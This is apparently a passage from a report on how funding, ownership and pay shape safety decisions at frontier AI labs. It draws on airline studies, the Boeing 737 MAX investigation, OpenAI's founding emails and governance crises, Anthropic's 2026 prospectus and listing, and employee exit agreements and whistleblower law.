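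*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits tended to precede higher rates of accidents and other safety incidents. The pattern was clearest among the smaller airlines. A struggling airline may spend less on maintenance or training, but poor management could also cause both the low profits and the accidents.

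Rose studied airlines' profits, not the number of competitors, so the result bears more on labs' need for money than on races between them. It suggests watching the labs that are short of cash, particularly the smaller ones. The comparison with labs is limited, though, because airline accidents are public, investigators examine them, and regulators set minimum standards for maintenance. Rose also had three decades of records from dozens of airlines, and nobody could yet repeat the study with five frontier labs, whose products change completely every year or two.

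Going public also changes a company's finances. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared technology companies that listed on the stock market with others that applied to list and then withdrew. Companies that withdraw may be weaker to begin with, so Bernstein used changes in the Nasdaq share index just after each application, because a fall leads some companies to withdraw for reasons that have little to do with their own research.

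Companies that went public produced about as many patents as before, but those patents received about 40% fewer citations from later patents than they would have if the company had stayed private. Some of the best inventors left, and those who stayed did less original work. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new people and buying inventions from others.

A listing such as Anthropic's could weaken safety research if that research resembles the exploratory work that declined in these companies. But Bernstein measured the originality of patents, and a company could do less original research and still test its products more carefully. Listed companies must also disclose their risks, and their shareholders can sue more easily. The study is better evidence that a lab's researchers may leave or change what they work on than that the lab will release more dangerous models.

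### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from one sensor caused the MCAS flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had launched the aircraft in 2011, after Airbus began selling a more fuel-efficient version of the competing A320.

*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports the findings of an 18-month investigation by the majority staff of the US House transportation committee. The documents they collected leave little doubt that the programme was under pressure over time and cost. A countdown clock hung in a room where managers met to discuss the programme. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly it. Some Boeing employees checked aircraft on behalf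 of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. In a 2016 company survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

The committee also found decisions that reduced safety. In 2013, Boeing employees discussed avoiding any description of MCAS as a new function, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training. Pilots later flew the aircraft without knowing that MCAS existed. Boeing also did not tell the FAA about a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic.

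The promise to Southwest and the 2013 discussion are strong evidence that the wish to avoid training costs affected what Boeing told regulators and pilots. None of the statistical studies can come as close to proving that a particular company's decision changed. It is less clear why Boeing let MCAS rely on one sensor. Engineers had assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds, and they could have made that mistake even with more time. The countdown clock shows that managers cared about the deadline, but it doesn't show which tests or design changes they would have added with another year.

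It is even harder to say how much of the pressure came from Airbus. Competition clearly influenced the decision to update an old design instead of starting again. But even without a rival, Boeing would have wanted to keep its costs down, and airlines would have wanted to save on training. The committee's staff treat competition with Airbus as a main source of the pressure, which is a reasonable inference, but nobody can observe how the programme would have gone without Airbus.

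Boeing also had a very valuable business to lose, and the 737 MAX crashes cost it more than $20 billion. The prospect of such losses did not prevent the crashes, probably because the people making the decisions did not believe the aircraft was dangerous.

The case is in one respect more worrying for AI than for aviation, because no American regulator has to approve a frontier model before release. Boeing needed the FAA's approval to sell the aircraft, and the pressure still affected what the FAA learned. But Boeing had a reason to hide information, because disclosure could trigger expensive requirements. A lab that faces no such requirements has less to gain by hiding a bad test result from the government.

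Investigators could explain the crashes because the aircraft carried flight recorders, and Congress could demand Boeing's internal messages. If a frontier model contributed to a cyberattack or an outbreak of disease, investigators might not be able to tell which model the attacker had used. If they couldn't, they would have little reason to ask for the lab's messages about its release schedule.

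## What funding agreements, trial exhibits and prospectuses show

For frontier labs, the closest equivalents to Boeing's internal messages come from a lawsuit and a stock-market listing. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, which went to trial in April 2026, made public a decade of private emails, a founder's journal and sworn testimony. To sell shares to the public, Anthropic had to describe its finances, its owners' powers and the dangers of its business. These documents are good evidence of what the founders feared and what investors asked for, but they contain much less about individual tests and releases.

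### OpenAI before it had investors

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Its founders announced that it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and its backers, including Musk, pledged $1 billion. It had no shares to sell and no product, so nobody could earn a return by rushing its research.

But the founders saw themselves in a race. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. In June Altman proposed that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In February 2016, in a discussion of salaries, Musk urged his colleagues to pay whatever it took to hire the best people, or DeepMind would beat them. He added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

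This fear soon led the founders to seek more money. In 2017 they concluded that keeping up with Google would take billions of dollars a year, far more than donors would give. They discussed a for-profit company with Musk but fell out over who would control it. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the co-founders, objected that Musk's terms could give him absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which was what they all feared from DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. Musk left the board in February 2018. That December he told the others that they had no chance of mattering beside Google without "billions per year immediately."

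At OpenAI, rivalry led to the need for capital. The emails are strong evidence that a competitor influenced the founders' decision to seek investors. But that decision concerned the company's structure, and the published emails do not show the founders giving up any test or precaution.

### Capped profits and Microsoft's money

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investment while the non-profit's board stayed in charge. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI told investors that its mission came before any duty to make a profit, and that they would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

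The cap probably did little to reduce investors' willingness to take risks. Broughman and Wansley describe a venture fund's "home run" as a return of at least ten times the investment, and a cap of 100 times the investment leaves nearly all of that reward in place.

Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and had committed about $13 billion by early 2023. It had no vote on OpenAI's board, but in return it became OpenAI's main supplier of computing power and gained a licence to build OpenAI's models into its own products. The licence excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it, so on paper the board could withhold OpenAI's most powerful system from Microsoft, the company's largest investor.

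In practice, Microsoft had more influence on OpenAI as a distributor than as a shareholder. The two companies had a joint safety board that reviewed new models before release. According to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. If he is right, this is the closest thing in OpenAI's early funding history to an investor bypassing a safety decision. Competition is a plausible motive, since Microsoft wanted to win search customers from Google, but a misunderstanding about procedure would look much the same from outside. It is also unknown what the review would have found.

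### The removal and return of Altman

On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors had no formal power to object. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Many of them also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a pending tender offer, an arranged sale of staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Within five days OpenAI announced Altman's return, with a mostly new board. Microsoft then received a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

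The evidence is mixed on whether the crisis was a victory of money over safety, as many people remember it. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and the new board had good reason to welcome its conclusion. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in 2024 that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

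Mira Murati testified for the Musk trial that when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman wrongly told her that the company's lawyers considered a new model exempt from review by the safety board. Her account is direct evidence of a dispute about whether a safety check applied, but weaker evidence of why Altman would have wanted to avoid the check, since a rival's launch, a customer's deadline or simple impatience could each explain it.

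The crisis shows that the board could not enforce its strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, when the staff and the company's main supplier opposed it. A later board that wanted to stop a release against management's wishes would have to expect the same resistance. The evidence does not show that the directors had decided to delay a model and that investors then overturned the decision.

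### Money that depended on a new structure

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to news reports, the investors could ask for their money back if the company did not convert to an ordinary for-profit structure within two years. In March 2025 OpenAI agreed to a round of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, led by the Japanese investment company SoftBank. SoftBank disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) called the unfinished conversion a real threat to the company. By then investors were buying existing shares at a valuation of $500 billion, and much of that valuation depended on the conversion.

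These terms are unusually clear evidence that funding influenced a decision, because they tie a specific sum and deadline to it. But the investors did not get everything they wanted. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, had a say in the conversion, and in May 2025 OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control.

OpenAI completed the recapitalisation in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The recapitalisation removed the caps on profit. The Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the directors, and OpenAI promised the attorneys general that the directors would consider only the mission on safety and security questions. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release.

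The investors therefore changed who would receive the profits, while public officials used the same negotiation to strengthen the safety rules, at least on paper. Outsiders lost something when the non-profit gave up its claim to all profits above the caps in exchange for its stake. Whether that exchange was fair is a serious question, but it is separate from whether OpenAI exposed outsiders to a more dangerous model.

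Under the October agreement, OpenAI's board could no longer decide alone that the company had reached AGI; a panel of independent experts would have to confirm it. Microsoft also gained rights, until 2032, to models built after that point. The board therefore lost its power to keep OpenAI's most advanced technology from the company's largest investor. This did not necessarily increase the danger, because a panel may judge more fairly than a board that could escape a contract by declaring AGI. But it does show that commercial bargaining can remove a safeguard before anyone has had reason to use it.

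OpenAI's next source of capital would be the stock market, but it has put off its listing until 2027. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Altman called a listing this year "ill-advised" and that the company wanted to see how investors received Anthropic first. For now, OpenAI has to persuade private investors in each funding round. It nevertheless paused training after the July break-in, before seeking tens of billions of dollars that autumn, so dependence on investors evidently does not rule out a costly interruption.

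### What Musk v. OpenAI settled

Musk, who had given OpenAI roughly $38 million, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the money's charitable purpose and that Microsoft had helped them. By then he had founded a competitor, xAI, so he also stood to gain from a ruling that held OpenAI back.

Brockman's journal from 2017 became the best-known exhibit. In one entry he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In another he worried that a promise to stay non-profit would turn out to be a lie if the founders set up a for-profit company a few months later. He also wrote that it would be wrong to take the non-profit away from Musk. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the journal selectively, and that Brockman wrote the passages while Musk was demanding control of the proposed company.

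A private journal is better evidence of motive than a mission statement, because its author isn't trying to persuade anyone. Brockman's entries show that at least one founder thought about becoming very rich while he was deciding how to structure OpenAI. They do not show that money decided the matter, since the need for computing power favored the same structure. He wrote them five years before ChatGPT, so they cannot show how he weighed the risks of any later release. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, but a chief executive can gain power and reputation from a launch without owning shares.

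In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had filed his claims too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The verdict therefore doesn't show whether the founders put money before the mission, and nobody asked the jury whether OpenAI had tested its models enough. Readers have to judge the founders' motives from the exhibits, which lawyers on both sides selected to win a case about a charity's assets.

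### Whether belief came before the money

OpenAI's founding emails partly support the view that labs rush because of what their leaders believe. Before there was a company to own shares in, Altman and Musk already wanted to reach advanced AI ahead of Google, so the prospect of a payout cannot explain why they started.

But the belief was about a competitor. Altman's argument to Musk would have been much weaker if Google had not owned DeepMind. Belief and competition therefore can't be treated as separate causes here, because the founders hurried because of what they thought a rival would do. Armstrong and colleagues include something similar in their model as enmity, the degree to which a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Musk's emails about DeepMind suggest that his enmity was high.

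Anthropic's history is similar. Its founders left OpenAI and said they wanted to build a company that put safety first. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, they also believed that leading on safety required building advanced models, not just theoretical work. Acting on this belief requires raising money and keeping up with the leading labs. The belief also justifies building a very profitable product, and the experiments on auditors suggest that people can sincerely hold a view that suits their interests.

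Cases where a lab's beliefs conflict with its financial interests are the most informative. Anthropic faced one in early 2026, when it refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September.

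A company interested only in the next year's revenue would probably have accepted the government's terms. Anthropic may have expected its stand to please staff and other customers, but it took a substantial risk, and it later warned investors that the dispute could discourage buyers. This is fairly good evidence that its leaders will give up money for a principle. But the principle concerned how customers use a model, and a lab could be firm about that and still rush its next release.

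### Who controls Anthropic

A company that wants to list on an American stock exchange must first file a prospectus. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Vote | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
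| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company belonging to seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

Public investors can own most of Anthropic and still never win a general vote. The founders own only about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that any four of the seven founders can normally direct the Class F vote. If no majority forms, the Class F share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

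This weakens one way investors could push a lab to take risks. A fund that wants faster releases cannot vote out the directors, but it can sell its shares. A falling share price would make it harder for the lab to raise money and to keep staff who receive shares as pay. The arrangement also protects the founders from shareholders who want more caution. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a sceptical commentary, calls the founders' control "impregnable" and answers only "Maybe" to the question of whether that should comfort anyone.

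The Trust is the main check on the founders, but it has no authority over strategy or daily management. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with others who would overrule or dismiss him. That could work for a lasting disagreement about the company's direction, but it would be slow for a dispute about one model in an industry where the median lead lasts seven weeks.

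The Trust also lacks full control over one of the four seats that make up its majority on the seven-member board. It elects three directors outright. It nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but that nominee also needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, according to *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a summary by the aggregator HeadTopics. Stock-exchange rules normally require independent directors on such a committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

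*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an essay published shortly before the filing, illustrates how much one board seat can matter. According to the essay, the Trust had filled only three of its four seats in early October, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties on the board. He would therefore have had the deciding vote in a split between the Trust's directors and the other three.

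Shareholders may also be able to override the Trust. When Anthropic first described it in 2023, the company said a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. According to loops, the trust agreement is not public. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, and thinks the trustees look more like guardians of good corporate governance than of AI safety. If he is right, the people with the most money in Anthropic's success could together remove the check held by trustees, who have no financial stake in it. They would have to do so openly, and many employees joined because of the company's stated purpose, so the power may be harder to use than it looks.

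The founders' majority will eventually lapse. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a summary of the final prospectus, says the process starts once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days, and takes another 450 days. The Los Angeles Times puts the whole process at about three years. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which make a hostile takeover harder. The Trust will keep its seats if its special share still exists.

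Delaware law also requires directors to balance profit against the public purpose, but only shareholders with a holding of at least a certain size can sue to enforce that duty. An outsider harmed by a model might sue for damages but cannot sue over how the directors struck the balance. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted by HeadTopics, expects the real test to come when public benefit is costly.

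### Computing bills and the pressure to grow

Money can influence a lab through its spending commitments as well as through votes. Anthropic has promised its suppliers at least $417 billion since late 2025, according to Yeni Şafak, which says the total could nearly double if it included contracts that are cancellable or still only planned. Other outlets give a figure of almost $900 billion, and counting those contracts probably explains most of the difference. The largest agreements, with SpaceX, Google and Amazon, are worth more than $100 billion each.

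The SpaceX contract suggests how much a delay could cost Anthropic. Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic will owe that amount whether its latest model is on sale or still in testing. The monthly payment is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

Anthropic's revenue also depends heavily on new models. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of it in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. This is perhaps the filing's clearest evidence of an incentive to keep releasing models. A three-month delay would not cost Anthropic 80% of its sales, because many customers would stay with the older model. But they could leave if a rival had something better, and the Los Angeles Times notes that many have no long-term contract and can stop spending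 at any time.

Anthropic had plenty of cash, however. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, enough to pay the SpaceX bill alone for about three and a half years. The headline loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 is misleading, because $72.4 billion of it came from the accounting treatment of convertible notes. The operating loss was $693 million. A company in this position can afford to wait a few weeks for a test. The danger is greater later, if growth is slower than expected while the payments continue.

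Growth had already slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. OpenAI cut its prices to about a fifth of their previous level in July, and Anthropic reduced the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September. Keeley's study of banks suggests that companies take more risks when competition erodes the future profits they stand to lose. Anthropic's filing shows that this erosion might be starting, although investors still valued the company at more than a trillion dollars.

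### What the warnings to investors can prove

Anthropic devotes 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages to risk factors, which are dangers that could reduce the value of its shares. SpaceX's risk factors took up 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Several of Anthropic's risk factors concern the conflict between safety and commercial success.

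Anthropic tells investors that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without such limits, as Yeni Şafak reports. It also warns that pursuing its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when this hurts shareholders in the near term, and it gives no assurance that it will achieve that purpose. These passages describe a company that feels pressure to compete and intends sometimes to resist it.

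Anthropic also presents safety as a commercial strength, and its founders' letter calls it "a deeply values-driven organization". The company warns that its own brand could be damaged, and that a serious accident at any frontier lab could provoke a public backlash against the whole industry. Anthropic therefore has a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety, since its own caution may not be enough to protect it.

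Such statements serve as legal protection, so they should not be read as confessions. American investors can sue a company whose prospectus contains an important falsehood or leaves out something that makes it misleading. The law protects many corporate forecasts from such suits, but not those made in a company's first public offering. Lawyers therefore list every danger they can think of, so that investors can't later claim they weren't warned. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common.

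Anthropic has also warned both that safety measures might slow it down and that its models might develop faster than its safeguards. The first warning covers it if caution loses it customers, and the second if haste causes an accident. A well-drafted prospectus would include both whichever pressure was stronger, so they cannot show which one governs the company's decisions. They are reasonable evidence that both incentives exist, since the company and its lawyers thought them serious enough to mention. Details such as revenue, contract values and voting rights are much firmer evidence, because the company would face serious legal trouble if it misstated them.

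The warning about profit may make it legally safer for directors to postpone a lucrative model, because a shareholder who sues over the delay will have bought the shares after reading that it might happen. The warning does not require directors to show such restraint.

### The November listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above its initial range of $70 to $78. They opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, and later fell to around $99. The listing and a $26 billion private share sale together raised more than $107 billion, according to The Korea Times.

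Investors were therefore willing to pay more than Anthropic first asked for, despite its warnings about catastrophe and forgone profit. The price alone doesn't show whether they believed that safety would help the business or ignored warnings that they thought would never matter.

The founders' combined stake was worth nearly $150 billion at the issue price, and they have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that they hold roughly equal shares, in which case each would keep a little over $4 billion of this stake. The pledge weakens but doesn't remove the personal motive for a risky release, and a founder who wants to fund good causes may still want the shares to rise.

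The other shareholders' incentives also matter. One research firm expected index funds to buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Because these funds own parts of most large companies, they have a reason to favour caution, but they cannot outvote the founders. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Micron and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought shares in the private sale. All of them supply computing equipment or services to the industry, and most would profit if labs trained more models sooner.

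Amodei has also said that he hopes to borrow money once Anthropic has a strong credit rating. Heavy debt could tempt the company to gamble at its lenders' expense, a general risk of debt that Jensen and Meckling described, but a company that needs a good rating also has to look dependable.

### Labs inside larger companies

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division do not have to satisfy new investors every year, and their parent companies can pay for a delay out of advertising revenue. If the need for outside capital were the main cause of haste, they should be slower and more careful than OpenAI and Anthropic. But the parent companies also have established businesses that a rival's product can threaten. Google combined DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in April 2023, a few months after the launch of ChatGPT.

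A parent company can impose its wishes without attaching conditions to a funding round. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, but the talks failed in 2021. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds shares with extra votes, so outside shareholders have no more power to force a decision than they do at Anthropic. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) makes this comparison. But Meta has no equivalent of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to elect most of its board.

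xAI started in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a legal form similar to Anthropic's, but dropped that status within about a year. As part of SpaceX it now has an unusual relationship with a competitor. Anthropic's payments of $3.1 billion a month would bring SpaceX about $37 billion a year, so Musk's company profits from Anthropic's growth even if xAI's own models fall behind. This should reduce the cost to SpaceX of losing the race, though it also gives the company money with which to keep running.

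## What employees' contracts, pay and testimony show

Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's founders can outvote their shareholders, but they can't build a model without researchers, who can move to a rival within weeks. Labs therefore give researchers very high pay, much of it in shares. Until 2024, OpenAI also used these shares to discourage former employees from criticising the company.

### How labs pay their staff

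New employees usually receive shares that vest, or become theirs to keep, in instalments over several years. Anthropic's employees wait six months for their first instalment, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. OpenAI cut its wait from a year to six months in 2025 and abolished it that December. It reportedly wanted new staff to take risks, in the sense of ambitious projects rather than unsafe releases, without fearing that they might lose their jobs before earning any shares. The change also means that new employees lose less money if they resign in protest.

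Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so staff often have to wait for a tender offer or a company buyback. In 2025 Anthropic let people who had worked there for at least two years sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million per person, as The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports. In a much larger sale that October, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion in shares, according to tportal's *AI div spreman za izlazak na burzu*. Anthropic's share sales and buybacks before its listing totaled billions of dollars but were smaller than OpenAI's, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026).

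Employees who sold in Anthropic's 2025 buyback missed most of the later gains. The buyback valued the company at $61.5 billion, and the listing price valued it at about 24 times as much. Each share gained less than that because Anthropic had issued new shares. Staff who saw this happen have good reason to hold their shares and to care how well the next model does.

Labs also began to bid for individual researchers in 2025. Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people could get that much, and not simply as a signing bonus. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted about $250 million over four years from Meta, according to the New York Times. In August OpenAI promised special bonuses to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, roughly a third of its staff.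 The Verge reported that these ranged from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million, paid in instalments over two years, which gave people a reason to stay.

Salaries are high even without shares. Anthropic pays staff software engineers, a senior grade, between $350,000 and $850,000, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would run its testing for catastrophic dangers, at $555,000 plus shares. Safety work at this level evidently pays well, but neither company publishes how many shares it gives each team, and the shares can be worth far more than the salary.

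These figures show how much employees have at stake, but not which behaviour the labs reward. A retention bonus pays the same whenever the next model ships. Competition for staff can also make researchers more willing to object to a launch, because those who could easily get a job at a rival risk little by objecting. People also don't simply go where the pay is highest. SignalFire, an investment firm, found in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Anthropic's reputation for safety may have helped to keep them, but so may the rapid growth in the value of their shares.

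### What Anthropic's listing means for its staff

Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the day of the listing and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its first quarterly results early in 2027. To sell the rest, they need a plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. They can set up a plan only in a five-day window around the quarterly results, and many then have to wait 60 days before the first sale. Companies usually impose such plans only on senior managers.

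Suppose an employee had vested shares worth $2 million at the issue price. She could sell $200,000 worth on the first day and $700,000 worth after the results, and would have to sell the remaining $1.1 million through a plan. The 60-day wait is longer than the seven weeks that the median leading model stays in the lead, so she can't easily rush out a model and sell her shares while people are excited about it. But she may still be able to sell most of her shares within a year or so, long before some kinds of harm would be discovered.

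The seven co-founders, who have the most influence over releases, also have to hold their shares the longest. The restriction generally lasts until Anthropic reports its results for the third quarter of 2027 or for 365 days, whichever comes first. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes an exception that lets them transfer up to 29% of their shares about six months after the listing.

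The staged sale dates would let Anthropic check whether employees argue for bolder launches once they have sold some of their shares. Outsiders can't check this because they see neither the arguments nor most of the sales.

A public share price could also distract staff. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed 17.1% above the issue price on the first day and fell as much as 10% before trading opened the next morning. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that large financial incentives would make it harder to keep employees who are committed to the company's mission. Free Press Journal reports that interviewers ask applicants how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One anonymous applicant wrote online that they would not be happy. The question shows that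 Anthropic takes the conflict seriously, but it probably does little to screen out people who care mainly about money, since most applicants can guess the right answer.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an unusually strict agreement. They had to promise never to criticise the company and could not reveal that they had made the promise. If they refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, they could lose their vested equity, which was pay they had already earned. Employees who leave a company normally lose only their unvested shares.

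OpenAI could use its exit paperwork to put pressure on former employees in several ways. They had 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their vested equity, which OpenAI called units. In some cases the company sent long, complicated documents, gave people seven days to sign, and resisted requests for more time to consult a lawyer. It could also exclude former employees from tender offers, so even those who kept their units might be unable to sell them.

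Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, left in April 2024 without signing the company's non-disparagement agreement. He expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, which he said was around 85% of his family's wealth. His refusal is stronger evidence of sincerity than almost any public statement by a lab employee, because he believed he was giving up most of what he owned to stay free to speak.

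The day after the first report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that the company had already begun to change its paperwork. Piper then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that allowed the company to cancel equity. He may have signed them without reading every clause, but the policy was not a clerical error, because other executives had signed the exit letters.

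On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It released them from the promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual, and removed the clause from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity. The following month, after complaints from former staff, the company said it would let current and former employees take part in tender offers on the same terms.

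OpenAI clearly used money to influence what people said about it. The public may have missed warnings as a result, although nobody has shown that a particular employee hid a particular danger. Former employees' silence before May 2024 is also poor evidence of what they thought of the company, because both satisfied and frightened people would have said little.

In July 2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had also barred people from criticising it. He said the company was removing the clauses and that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns. As far as anyone has reported, these agreements did not threaten vested shares.

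### The "Right to Warn" letter and the law since

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. The signatories argued that labs have little obligation to share what they know about the dangers of their models, and that employees are among the few people who could hold the labs to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried the signatories did not involve illegal acts.

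They asked labs to accept four principles:

- Labs would not make or enforce agreements that stop people from criticising them over risks, or take away vested pay for such criticism.
- Staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- Labs would support open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
- Labs would not punish employees who went public after other channels had failed.

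OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was important and already had an anonymous hotline. It did not accept the fourth principle, under which a company would tolerate leaks of confidential information. A month later, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had discouraged staff from going to regulators. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to do so.

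California has since enacted part of what the letter called for. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. For this purpose, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The largest developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

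California's new whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the most serious safety risks, so a researcher who trains models and sees something alarming may not qualify. It covers reports to the authorities or to managers with the power to act, but not to newspapers. An employee who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast has no specific danger to report, so the law would do little to protect her job if she said so.

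### What people said when they left

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in the same week as the report about exit agreements. He had jointly led the Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a judgement about the company's culture. He also made a first-hand claim about management's decisions, saying that his team had struggled to get enough computing power.

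Other people supported the second claim. When OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune cited half a dozen people who said that the team never received that much and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. This is some of the best evidence from employees that a lab gave safety work fewer resources than it had promised, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. Every team wanted more computing power after the success of ChatGPT, and the accounts do not show whether managers refused because of a rival, paying customers or doubts about the research. Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". Leike soon joined Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI.

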